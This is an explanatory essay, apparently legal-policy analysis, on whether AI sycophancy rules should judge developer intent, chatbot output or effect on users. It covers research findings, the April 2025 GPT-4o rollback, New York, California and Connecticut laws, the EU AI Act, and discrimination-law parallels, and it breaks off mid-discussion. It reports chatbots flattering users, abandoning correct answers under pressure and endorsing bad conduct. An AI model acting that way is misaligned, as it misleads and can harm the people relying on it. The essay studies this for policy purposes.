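# Should AI sycophancy be judged by training intent or by observed effect?

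## What sycophancy is and what a rule against it must define

AI sycophancy is the tendency of an AI system to agree with, validate or flatter a user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. Most such systems are chatbots that run on large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to continue a conversation. Researchers had measured the behaviour for several years before the public became widely aware of it in April 2025, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released an update to its GPT-4o model and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.

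Lawmakers have since begun to write rules against sycophancy. They have to decide whether a violation depends on the developer's purpose in training the chatbot, the words the chatbot produces, or the effect of those words on the reader. The same chatbot could break a rule based on one of these and comply with a rule based on another.

### Four forms

The form that researchers study most is agreement with a false claim. A user writes that she boils her tap water to get the lead out, and asks whether that is enough. The chatbot replies that boiling is a smart precaution and that her family is safe. (Boiling does not remove lead.)

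A chatbot can also abandon a right answer under pressure. Suppose a user asks for 17 times 24 and gets the correct answer, 408. The user says it looks wrong, without giving a reason, and the chatbot apologizes and offers 398. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants for this behavior by challenging their answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" One of the five, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of the questions.

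Another form of sycophancy is praising weak work. For example, a student might ask whether a short story with a stock plot is ready for a magazine, and the chatbot calls it a stunning debut that editors will fight over. Sharma and colleagues found that assistants gave more positive feedback on a poem, an argument or a mathematical solution when the user claimed to like it or to have written it.

The last form is endorsing bad conduct. A man says he read his girlfriend's messages while she slept, and asks whether he did anything wrong. The chatbot tells him that he needed clarity and had every right to look. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) by Myra Cheng and colleagues, covers this under "moral endorsement". It also covers a subtler form, accepting the user's framing. Suppose a car nearly hits someone, who then asks how to become more fearless. A reply full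 of tips on courage contains no falsehood or compliment, but it leaves out the obvious point that the fear was reasonable.

### Politeness, warmth, empathy and personalization

A definition of sycophancy must distinguish agreement that goes too far from agreement with a user who is right. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes three conditions, all of which must hold. First, the user gives a cue, such as a belief, a preference or a picture of themselves. Second, the reply shifts toward that cue. Third, the shift damages what the paper calls epistemic integrity, which covers grounding in evidence, honesty about uncertainty, and correction where the user needs it. A polite tone does not count as a shift, and empathy may count as one but need not damage epistemic integrity.

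*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the boundary with a team lead who is frustrated that a colleague missed a deadline. She suspects, without evidence, that he did it on purpose, and she wants a draft complaint. A sycophantic reply agrees that the delay was deliberate, on the grounds that a team lead would know best. A good reply acknowledges her frustration, points out that a missed deadline does not prove intent, and drafts a factual complaint. A reply can also fail in the opposite direction by getting the facts right but ignoring her frustration entirely, which the paper calls the paternalism trap. Pulipaka and colleagues found that models instructed to put accuracy first tended to fall into this trap, which is a concern for any rule that treats every kind word as evidence of a violation.

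The same case shows why a change of answer is weak evidence of sycophancy by itself. If the team lead later produces a verified message in which the colleague admits to sabotage, the chatbot should change its view. *BASIL* (2025), another proposal for measuring sycophancy, criticizes tests that only count how often a model switches, because the user's objection may contain real evidence that makes switching rational.

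In practice, warmth and sycophancy are harder to distinguish than these definitions suggest. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026), 877 people read conversations and rated the chatbot, and ratings of sycophancy were consistently linked with ratings of empathy. A regulator who asked users whether a chatbot was sycophantic might therefore be partly measuring how empathetic they found it.

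Personalization means adapting replies to what the system knows about the user. Giving a vegetarian recipes without meat is harmless, but personalization becomes a problem when the user's profile changes the system's judgment. In *Alignment Without Understanding*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) imagine a user who wants to put all his retirement savings into one cryptocurrency, and a chatbot that approves, "especially given your expertise in finance". In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) found some evidence of this effect in tests of 14 models. Placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points.

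### Why definitions differ

In ordinary English, a sycophant has a motive. The dictionary definitions that Rehani and colleagues collected emphasize insincere praise and advantage for the flatterer. A chatbot can't win a promotion by flattering people, and Du and colleagues trace its flattery instead to training data, optimization objectives and design choices. Most researchers have therefore dropped motive and define sycophancy as a pattern in a model's output. They also do so because, as *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) notes, intent can't be observed directly in most experiments. This definition leaves out the chatbot's motive, but the developer is a company with its own purposes, and its records may show what they were.

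Even when motive is left out of the definition, researchers disagree about which outputs count as sycophancy. Ye and colleagues sorted 70 papers by whether the sycophancy concerned the user's position or the user as a person, and by whether it was explicit or implicit. Forty-four papers covered models openly giving in on checkable claims. Only one covered implicit deference to the user's abilities, such as lowering the standard for feedback without saying so. Of the 106 experts they also surveyed, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem. But when the experts rated 24 specific behaviours, the reliability of any single expert's ratings was just 0.18, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement.

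"Beyond what is warranted" implies some correct amount of agreement, and studies also use different baselines for that amount. *ELEPHANT* compares models with answers that people wrote. *BASIL* uses an ideal reasoner who updates on the same evidence by the rules of probability. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compares an affirming chatbot with a neutral one that presents several perspectives.

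These choices can reverse a result. Ye and colleagues point out that SycEval, a benchmark that tests whether models give up correct answers when users object, ranked Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model it covered, while *ELEPHANT* ranked Gemini as the least. Both rankings may well be right, because the behaviours are separable inside the models. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) found that adjusting a model's internal activations could raise or lower its sycophantic agreement while barely affecting its sycophantic praise, and the reverse. So a developer's chatbot could pass a test for factual capitulation and still praise every user's poetry, and a rule that forbids "sycophancy" without naming the behaviours would leave it unclear whether the developer had complied.

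### How a chatbot learns from preferences

Developers build a chatbot in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns from curated examples of questions with good answers. Preference training comes after that, and in its classic form it has these steps:

1. The model writes two replies to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one.
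2. From many such picks, developers train a reward model, a second model that gives any reply a score. They fit the scores so that the gap between two replies predicts which one people prefer.
3. The chatbot writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and the training process adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring replies become more likely.

The usual formula for the second step sets the probability that people prefer reply A to reply B at 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 1 gives about 73%. Suppose raters choose the more flattering of two otherwise equal replies 55 times in 100. The reward model then learns a gap of about 0.2 in favour of flattery. That gap is small, but it can recur across many prompts, and each time the third step trains the chatbot towards the higher-scoring, more flattering reply. The figure of 55 is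 invented but plausible. In the preference data that Sharma and colleagues analysed, a single feature of a reply changed the probability of preference by up to about 6%, and matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features.

It is unclear whether human ratings cause sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only a weak preference for validating replies in three large datasets, and it was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models at each stage of training and found that, after supervised fine-tuning, they already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after preference training. If that holds for large commercial models, an inquiry into a developer's intent would have to cover its choice of example answers as well as its rewards.

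Some rewards measure quality, as rated by people who follow instructions to judge whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe. Others measure user approval, typically through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI added a reward signal based on user approval in the April 2025 update. Its early assessment was that the changes in that update had together weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

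An engagement-optimized reward scores replies by how long, how often or how eagerly people keep using the product. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes one from Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters. In its simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent another message afterwards. The company trained a reward model on these labels, had the chatbot draft several replies, and showed the user the one with the highest score. This did not retrain the chatbot itself, which the paper describes as a later step. Average conversation length rose by up to 70%, and user retention by more than 30%. An engagement reward can produce flattery that nobody asked for, but only if flattery keeps people typing.

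### One business plan, from reward to harm

Maya, an invented user, earns $4,000 a month and has $15,000 in savings. She wants to sell houseplants by subscription. She needs 400 subscribers to replace her salary and has nine, all friends. She describes the plan to a chatbot and asks whether she should hand in her notice on Friday. The chatbot replies that the idea is brilliant, that she clearly has the instincts for it, and that most people never find the courage.

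A better reply could have been just as friendly. It might have told her that wanting to leave makes sense, that nine friends' responses are poor evidence of how 400 strangers would respond, and that she could try to reach 50 paying customers before she resigns.

The score the applause gets depends on the reward. A careful rater told to check the reasoning would mark it down, but Maya is delighted and presses thumbs-up. The applause also scores well on engagement, because she stays for another hour to choose a name, a logo and the wording of her resignation letter.

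The praise turns Maya's doubt into confidence, so she resigns, and five months later her savings are gone. But every step from the reward to the loss can fail. A reward makes some replies more likely but doesn't determine any one of them. Maya might discount the praise because she knows that chatbots overpraise. She might have resigned whatever the chatbot wrote, in which case the reply didn't cause the loss. The business might also succeed.

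### Where the three standards part

Under an intent standard, a violation depends on the developer's purpose or knowledge, so an investigator starts with the company's choice of rewards, test results and release decisions. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025), a list of questions by three former officials of US consumer-protection agencies, includes many about purpose or knowledge, such as what the company knew about the risks before release and whether it ran trials comparing the effects of sycophantic and non-sycophantic behaviour on growth and retention.

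Under an output standard, which forbids certain replies as such, the transcript is enough, provided that someone can judge how good Maya's plan really was. Under an effect standard the evidence lies with the users: what Maya came to believe and do, compared with what she would have believed and done after a different reply. (Several US bills of 2026 lean this way, as Ye and colleagues observe, by defining sycophancy through its consequences.)

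The choice between judging sycophancy by training intent and by observed effect hardly matters when a developer deliberately trains a model to flatter people and the flattery seriously harms them. It does matter in the cases below.

| Case | Intent standard | Output standard | Effect standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad aim without harm: the developer rewards session length, knowing that applause prolongs sessions. Maya gets the applause, asks her sister, and keeps her job. | Violation | Violation | No violation |
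| Bad aim that misfires: the developer uses the same reward, but the chatbot still tells Maya that the plan is weak. | Violation | No violation | No violation |
| Harm without bad aim: the developer rewards rated quality and tests for flattery in good faith. The chatbot applauds anyway, and Maya loses her savings. | No violation | Violation | Violation |
| Flattering words with neither: the same careful developer, the same applause, but Maya laughs it off. | No violation | Violation | No violation |
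| Harm through silence: the same careful developer. Maya mentions her plan and asks only for a resignation letter. The chatbot writes it without comment, and she loses her savings. | No violation | No violation, if the rule lists only forbidden phrases | Violation, if a warning would have stopped her |

Cases in the row for flattering words with neither aim nor harm may be more common than one would guess. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people a range of economic decisions, some with a chatbot's advice and some without. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument when that argument favoured the option the person already leaned toward. But people who leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together after a chat than without one. This result is an average over experimental tasks, so it doesn't rule out a case like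 Maya's in the sample. Still, it means that a transcript full of flattery is weak evidence that the flattery pushed anyone further in the direction they already leaned.

A rule against intentional sycophancy must define intent, as OpenAI's April 2025 update shows. The company described the behaviour as unintended and withdrew the model within days. But some of its expert testers had reported before launch that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and managers released it anyway because the users who tried it liked it. If intent means only purpose, the release did not violate the rule, but if it includes what a developer knowingly accepted, the answer depends on how much the managers could understand from a remark like "slightly off".

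## What current laws and proposals look at

New York and California both passed laws in 2026 against chatbots that flatter children. Flattering words alone violate New York's law. California's legislators began with a definition based on purpose or effect, then replaced it with a rule about excessive praise. Other rules rely on foreseeability, design goals or likely harm, so a developer that sells one chatbot everywhere has to satisfy several standards.

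Most of the American rules belong to a recent wave of state laws on companion chatbots, AI systems that hold ongoing, human-like conversations. These can include general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts 12 such laws by September 2026. Most require "reasonable measures" to protect minors from sexual content, emotional manipulation and features that maximize engagement. Colorado's, for example, requires operators to safeguard teenagers against simulated emotional dependence (Colorado Department of Law, 2026).

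### New York: the words are enough

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's bill S9051B on October 28, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The bill, *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (New York State Senate, 2026), lists twelve kinds of features that operators may not provide to minors. One is any design feature that will, at any point in a conversation, "generate outputs that engage in flattery or sycophancy with the user". The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, as well as damages, the profits from the violation, and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and of algorithms trained on it.

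This is an output standard. The clause doesn't mention purpose or knowledge, and the state doesn't have to show that a child believed the flattery or acted on it. If Maya, who is 15, wants to leave school to sell houseplants and the chatbot tells her the plan is brilliant, the operator may have broken the law, even if it tested carefully for flattery and Maya laughs off the praise and goes to class. If she asks only for a letter to her school and the chatbot writes it without comment, it hasn't flattered her, but a court might still decide that going along with the plan was "sycophancy", which the statute doesn't define.

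An operator would probably argue for a narrower reading, because the ban covers "design features" and one stray compliment is arguably not a design feature. But the phrase "at any point" suggests that a single reply can be enough. The attorney general can write rules that could settle the question.

The operator's knowledge does matter for age, because the statute defines a "covered minor" as a user whom the operator actually knows to be under 18. But an operator can't avoid the restriction by not asking users' ages. It may offer the listed features only if the user isn't a covered minor and it has used an approved method to check.

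Another clause forbids outputs that "optimize user engagement" in ways that supersede the chatbot's safety guardrails. "Optimize" sounds like a purpose, and the developer's choice of reward would be natural evidence of it. But the clause applies to outputs, so a prosecutor might try to prove a violation from transcripts alone. Read literally, the clause also wouldn't cover flattery by a chatbot that has no guardrail against it.

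The first draft of the bill, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), had a narrower flattery clause, which covered only outputs that "prioritize flattery or sycophancy with the user over the user's safety". Effusive praise for a teenager's dull poem would rarely have met that test, because it seldom affects the user's safety, but it may well violate the final text. The draft also let injured people sue. If a user harmed themself after a chatbot encouraged it, the court would have presumed that the chatbot contributed to the injury unless the defendant showed otherwise. Legislators dropped both the private lawsuits and the presumption, so only the attorney general can now enforce the law.

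### California: from purpose or effect to excessive praise

California's SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In June 2026 the bill would have required operators to prevent "excessively sycophantic" replies to children. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis for legislators, sets out the definition, which had two parts:

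1. A reply was sycophantic if it validated what the user wanted or preferred "for the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement".
2. It was excessively sycophantic if it was also likely to substantially subvert or impair the user's autonomy, decision-making or choice.

Because the first part said "or", prosecutors could have used internal documents to prove purpose, or tried to prove effect with usage data showing that the main result of validation was to keep people chatting. That is an effect on the company's usage figures. Only the second part covered the effect on the child, and it required prosecutors to show that harm was likely, even if no child had been injured.

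The word "primary" would have caused trouble whether the test was purpose or effect. A developer that trains on thumbs-up ratings can say that its main purpose was to please users and that longer sessions were a by-product. Validation also has effects besides engagement, such as cheering people up, and it's unclear how a court would decide which was primary.

The Assembly amended the bill on August 17 and August 28, as LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) records, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 10. The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces, omits the earlier definition and doesn't mention sycophancy. From July 1, 2027, operators that allow child users must take reasonable measures to prevent their chatbots from using "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context".

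The final clause combines an output standard with a duty of care. The operator must try to prevent a kind of reply, but it breaks the law only if it fails to take reasonable measures. So a careful developer whose chatbot gives one gushing reply has a defence in California that it may not have in New York. Intent affects the penalty. A public prosecutor can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. A child, or a parent acting for the child, can sue only after actual harm. Financial harm must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to serious emotional distress.

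Suppose a chatbot overpraises 1,000 children, and a court counts one violation for each. In California, the maximum penalty is $5 million if the operator was negligent and $15 million if it acted intentionally. If it took reasonable measures, there is no violation. In New York, the maximum is $25 million in all three cases. Proving intent rather than negligence therefore raises the maximum by $10 million in California but does not change it in New York.

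The final wording is also much narrower than the behaviour that researchers study. Of the four forms of sycophancy, it clearly covers only praise of weak work. A chatbot isn't praising anyone when it agrees that boiling removes lead from water or abandons the right answer to 17 times 24. Telling a boy that he had every right to read his girlfriend's messages is a borderline case. The June definition might have covered that reply, but it applied to validation of "preferences or desires", so it also would not have covered agreement with many false factual claims.

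Another part of the statute may cover some of these cases. Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, an operator must assess the foreseeable risks of physical, financial and severe psychological harm to children, then reasonably mitigate the risks it finds. This works like an effect standard applied before release, and it would clearly cover bad advice about lead.

Operators must also hire independent auditors, with the first audits due by January 2029 for chatbots already on the market and further audits every two years. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. The auditor must report whether the operator set up and followed policies to comply with the law, and describe how the operator tested its mitigations. But the statute doesn't require the auditor to measure how often the chatbot flatters children or how the flattery affects them,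 so an operator with good paperwork could probably pass with a mediocre chatbot.

### Connecticut: what a developer could have foreseen

Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law on May 27, 2026, according to Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law*. Tobey and colleagues explain that its approach differs from that of most states. It forbids companies to offer minors a companion chatbot if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. IBTimes UK's *Connecticut Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Banning AI Sex Chatbots for Minors* reports that these include prioritizing validation over factual accuracy. This provision would cover the reply about lead, which California's flattery clause misses.

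Foreseeability is an objective kind of mental-state requirement. It concerns what a reasonable developer would have expected, so a prosecutor doesn't need to find an employee who actually expected it.

The word "capable" is difficult because any chatbot built on a large language model will sometimes agree with something false. If a chatbot does this once in 10,000 replies, and 1,000 teenagers each send it 20 messages a day, it will happen about twice a day. After several years of published research on sycophancy, a developer can hardly call this unforeseeable. Read literally, the clause might bar every general-purpose chatbot from serving Connecticut's teenagers. A court could avoid that result by relying on the word "prioritizing", since a chatbot that nearly always corrects errors arguably doesn't prioritize validation.

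Newsom had a similar worry in 2025, when he vetoed AB 1064, an earlier California bill against chatbots that were "foreseeably capable" of harming children. He wrote that it might unintentionally amount to a total ban on minors' use of these products. The bill that followed, SB 1119, calls for "reasonable measures".

Connecticut's list also covers variable reinforcement schedules, which deliver rewards unpredictably as a slot machine does, when a system uses them "for the purpose of maximizing engagement time", according to PPC Land's *Connecticut's AI bill targets companion bots, hiring tools and frontier models*. So an operator's purpose matters when its chatbot gives unpredictable rewards, but apparently not when it validates a false belief. Penalties for violations involving minors reach $25,000 each. Users and parents can also sue for actual and punitive damages, according to the law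 firm DLA Piper (2026). This is a considerable risk for a company that can't be sure which of its chatbot's abilities a court would call foreseeable.

### Dark patterns, deception and manipulation

State attorneys general have tried to apply existing consumer law to sycophancy. In December 2025, 42 of them wrote to 13 AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Chai. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the attorneys general called sycophantic and delusional outputs "dark patterns", designs that steer people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. The letter is not a law, but its signatories enforce consumer-protection statutes, so it gives some idea of how they might argue a case.

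The letter made 16 requests, including that companies test for harmful sycophantic outputs before release, notify users who had received them, and separate revenue optimization from decisions about model safety. The last request is relevant to a company's purpose, because a company that kept the two apart could more easily show that it hadn't flattered people for money.

California's privacy law defines a dark pattern as an interface "designed or manipulated with the substantial effect of subverting or impairing user autonomy", decision-making or choice. The June version of SB 1119 took its language about autonomy from this definition. The test is the interface's effect, even though "designed" suggests a purpose. Under the state's privacy regulations, a company's intent is a factor but doesn't decide the question. An interface can also count as a dark pattern if the company knew about an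 unintended effect and failed to fix it.

These regulations concern privacy choices and don't apply directly to what a chatbot writes. If they were applied to a case like OpenAI's April 2025 update, though, how quickly the company withdrew the update would matter as well as what its managers knew.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, doesn't need to prove intent to show deception. Under its 1983 policy statement, a statement or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, on a point that is likely to affect their choices about a product. This test is hard to apply to flattery, because a statement like "Your story is a stunning debut" is about the user's story rather than the product, and many people would take it as an opinion. The FTC would have a stronger case against a company that advertises honest feedback and then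 sells a chatbot that praises everything.

The FTC can also act against unfair practices, which cause or are likely to cause substantial injury. The injury must be one that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. That is closer to an effect standard, and it would let a company argue that warmth and encouragement do more good than harm. (States have similar laws of their own, and eight of them sued OpenAI under theirs in October 2026.)

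The EU's AI Act addresses both intent and effect in Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since February 2025. The article covers AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones, "with the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour" of people. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The article sets further conditions beyond "objective, or the effect". The system must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause them to take one they wouldn't otherwise have taken, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A developer with a bad objective and a harmless chatbot would therefore not violate the article.

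The Act might also not cover harm caused without a bad aim. Suppose the adult Maya resigns because of the chatbot's praise and loses her savings, although the developer had rewarded only rated quality. The effect on her may well meet the Act's conditions about distortion and harm, but it's doubtful that the praise was a "purposefully manipulative" technique. According to the preamble, the company need not have intended significant harm. That doesn't fully settle the matter, because "purposefully" seems to refer to the manipulation, and a company can intend to manipulate people without intending to hurt them.

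China's internet regulator came closer to a pure intent standard in its December 2025 draft measures on human-like AI services. Under the draft, providers could not make it a design goal to replace social interaction, control users' psychology or induce addiction and dependence. A provider that caused dependence unintentionally would not have violated that clause. However, the draft also included duties that applied regardless of the provider's purpose, such as watching for signs of dependence and reminding users to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

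### Vagueness and ordinary praise

Business groups objected to almost every version of these rules, arguing mainly that developers couldn't tell what was forbidden. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce complained that "sycophantic" was pejorative and subjectively defined, and asked for a ban on specific, identifiable conduct instead. The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, argued that the June definition was too vague to comply with and would invite censorship. The Assembly committee's staff suggested that the bill's author might clarify that definition.

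The final text partly addresses these complaints. It refers to praise and flattery, which are easier to identify than "validating", and it no longer requires anyone to determine a company's primary purpose. But "excessive" and "disproportionate to the context" still leave much open to dispute.

New York's law drew the same criticism after it passed. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy institute, who asked "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The institute's *SB 5 in Five* also found undefined terms in Connecticut's law, including "inappropriate emotional dependence". The Business Council of New York State went further, arguing in a memo that the New York bill defined chatbots so broadly that it would effectively ban minors from essential online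 tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*.

Suppose a 12-year-old gets four out of ten fraction problems right, after getting one right the day before, and a chatbot tutor writes, "Great work, you're really getting this!" Four out of ten is not great work, but most teachers would say something similar because the child has improved and may otherwise give up. California's reference to context probably protects this reply. New York's statute has no such phrase. It exempts tools for research or technical assistance that can't respond on other topics, which might cover a tutor that only does mathematics, but not a general chatbot that helps with homework.

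With up to $25,000 at stake per violation, the cheapest way to comply may be to remove all encouragement from replies to minors. Chatbots would then be accurate but cold and paternalistic.

Supporters have mostly replied by pointing to the harm. *'As New York's mom Governor, I'm taking action'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Hochul as saying there had been "too many tragic incidents that should have been stopped". *A Victory for Children*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, addresses the drafting of SB 1119 a little more directly. It quotes Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, who says the bill was negotiated with stakeholders for months "to get this right". These are good reasons to act, but they don't help a developer distinguish encouragement from flattery. In New York, the attorney general's rules could help with that if they included worked examples.

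Another supporter of SB 1119, the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, told the committee that sycophancy is "a curated design choice" and not just a side effect. This is a claim about training intent, which a prosecutor doesn't have to prove under either state's final text, except to get California's higher penalty. The claim is also stronger than the evidence supports, because researchers still disagree about which stage of training produces most of the behaviour.

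### Free speech

The American Innovators Network also warned that a ban on excessive sycophancy might violate the First Amendment's protection of speech. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that an AI system has no speech rights of its own, so the question is whether restricting its output violates a person's rights. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about social media, Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that the connection to human expression may weaken as AI makes more of the choices. Developers don't write a chatbot's replies or determine the rules it learns, and the committee's staff concluded that a state can restrict an AI that is "operating on its own".

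The staff also acknowledged an opposing argument from the law professor Eugene Volokh and co-authors that a model's output may carry people's ideas and deserve protection when those people meticulously shape it to reflect their own views.

Together, these arguments put a developer in an awkward position. Showing that people at the company chose the flattery would help it claim protection, but would also come close to admitting training intent. Saying that the flattery emerged by accident would help the company under an intent standard but weaken its claim that the flattery was its own speech. Users might have a separate claim based on a right to receive information. The staff thought it unclear whether courts would extend children's right to information to text from a chatbot.

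The staff wrote that the bill generally covers abhorrent content that would probably get an adult into legal trouble if they said it to a child. That is plausible for sexual messages or encouragement to self-harm, but not for flattery, because an adult who overpraises a child's short story has done nothing unlawful. The aim of protecting children also doesn't guarantee that a law will survive in court. In 2011, the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. The June definition might have been easier to defend than the final one, because it covered only validation that was likely to impair a child's choices, but it would also have been harder for companies to apply.

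Courts have said little about this so far. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida rejected a First Amendment defence by Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, and let a lawsuit over a 14-year-old's suicide continue as a product-liability case. The case later settled, so it produced no ruling from a higher court. As of early December 2026, neither New York's nor California's flattery clause had taken effect, and no state had been able to enforce one.

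### The rules compared

| Rule | Trigger | Required mental state |
|---|---|---|
| New York S9051B, flattery clause | Outputs that engage in flattery or sycophancy with a minor | None as to the flattery |
| New York S9051B, engagement clause | Outputs that optimize engagement and supersede safety guardrails | None stated, though "optimize" may imply a purpose |
| New York, first draft | Outputs that put flattery above the user's safety | None stated |
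| California SB 1119, June 2026 text | Validation that serves engagement and is likely to impair a child's choices | Purpose, or none if the primary effect is engagement |
| California SB 1119, as signed | Failure to take reasonable measures against excessive praise or flattery of a child | Negligence for a penalty; intent triples the maximum |
| Connecticut, validation clause | Offering minors a chatbot that is foreseeably capable of prioritizing validation over accuracy | None beyond reasonable foreseeability |
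| Connecticut, reward schedules | Offering minors a chatbot that foreseeably uses unpredictable rewards | Purpose of maximizing engagement time |
| California privacy regulations on dark patterns | An interface that substantially impairs users' choices | None required; intent and uncorrected knowledge count as evidence |
| FTC deception standard | A statement or practice likely to mislead reasonable consumers on a material point | None |
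| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | A manipulative technique that distorts decisions, with significant harm caused or likely | Probably purpose as to the technique; objective or effect as to the distortion |
| China, draft measures of December 2025 | Making users' dependence a design goal | Purpose |

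## Intent and impact in discrimination law

American courts have argued about purpose and effect for more than fifty years, mostly in employment cases. An employer can be liable under either of two theories. Disparate treatment is intentionally treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex. Disparate impact is using a neutral practice that falls more heavily on a protected group without sufficient justification, whether or not the employer intended that effect. A delivery firm that throws away applications from women commits disparate treatment. If it instead requires every applicant to lift 50 kilograms, and few women can, the claim is disparate impact, and the firm has to explain why its drivers need to lift that much.

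Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the federal law against employment discrimination, allows claims based on either intent or impact. The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, which binds governments rather than private companies, forbids only intentional discrimination.

The outcome of a case often depends on who has to prove what. A party with the burden of production must present enough evidence for the court to consider the point. A party with the burden of persuasion must convince the court, and loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

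### Acting "because of" an effect or "in spite of" it

The police department in Washington, D.C., selected recruits with a vocabulary and reading test called Test 21. Black applicants failed it about four times as often as white applicants, and some of those who failed sued under the Constitution. An appeals court ruled for them, applying the stricter standards of Title VII. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court reversed, holding that a neutral test doesn't violate the Constitution merely because it affects one race more than another. The plaintiffs had to trace the effect to a discriminatory purpose. The justices worried that a rule based on effects alone would threaten many taxes, welfare rules and licensing laws that weigh more heavily on poor people, and therefore on Black people on average.

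Courts next had to decide what counts as a purpose. Helen Feeney, a civil servant in Massachusetts, got the second-highest score in a 1971 exam for a job with the state's Board of Dental Examiners. The state ranked her sixth, behind five male veterans, because its law put every veteran who passed ahead of nearly everyone else. More than 98% of the state's veterans were men. A lower court reasoned that the disadvantage to women was so inevitable that the state must have intended it.

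In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court voted 7–2 to uphold a state hiring preference for veterans that disadvantaged women. The majority accepted that the legislators could foresee this harm, but held that a discriminatory purpose requires more than foresight. The legislators must have chosen the policy "at least in part 'because of,' not merely 'in spite of,'" the harm, and the majority found that they had chosen it to reward veterans. The two dissenters thought that when an effect is so lopsided and foreseeable, the state should have to prove that sex played no part in its choice.

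This is a narrow idea of intent. A chatbot developer that rewarded user approval, knowing that flattery would follow but not wanting it, would have acted "in spite of" the flattery.

Officials rarely write down a discriminatory purpose, so courts usually have to infer it. *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977) concerned a Chicago suburb of 64,000 people, 27 of them Black, that had refused to rezone land for racially integrated, low-cost housing. The Supreme Court listed several kinds of circumstantial evidence:

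- The size of the effect. This is rarely enough alone, but it can be in an extreme case. In 1957, Alabama redrew the square boundary of Tuskegee as a 28-sided figure that left out nearly all of the city's Black voters.
- The history behind the decision, especially earlier discrimination by the same officials.
- The sequence of events. It would look suspicious if a village changed its zoning just after learning of plans for integrated housing.
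- Departures from the usual procedure, or from the considerations that usually decide such cases.
- Minutes, reports and statements from the time of the decision.

The housing company lost, partly because the village had zoned the land for single-family houses since 1959 and had followed its normal procedure. The company had to persuade the court that race was a motive. If it had succeeded, the village could still have won by persuading the court that it would have made the same decision anyway.

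### Three steps for proving intent

For individual claims under Title VII, courts use a more structured method. In 1964 the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas laid off Percy Green, a Black mechanic and civil-rights activist. Green took part in protests against the company, including one in which drivers blocked the roads to its plant with their cars. When he applied for a mechanic's job the next year, the company rejected him and gave the protest as its reason. In *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973), the Supreme Court set out an order of proof:

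1. The plaintiff must prove a prima facie case, the initial showing that is enough to require an answer. Green had to show that he belonged to a racial minority, that he had applied and was qualified, that the company had rejected him, and that it had then kept looking for people with his qualifications.
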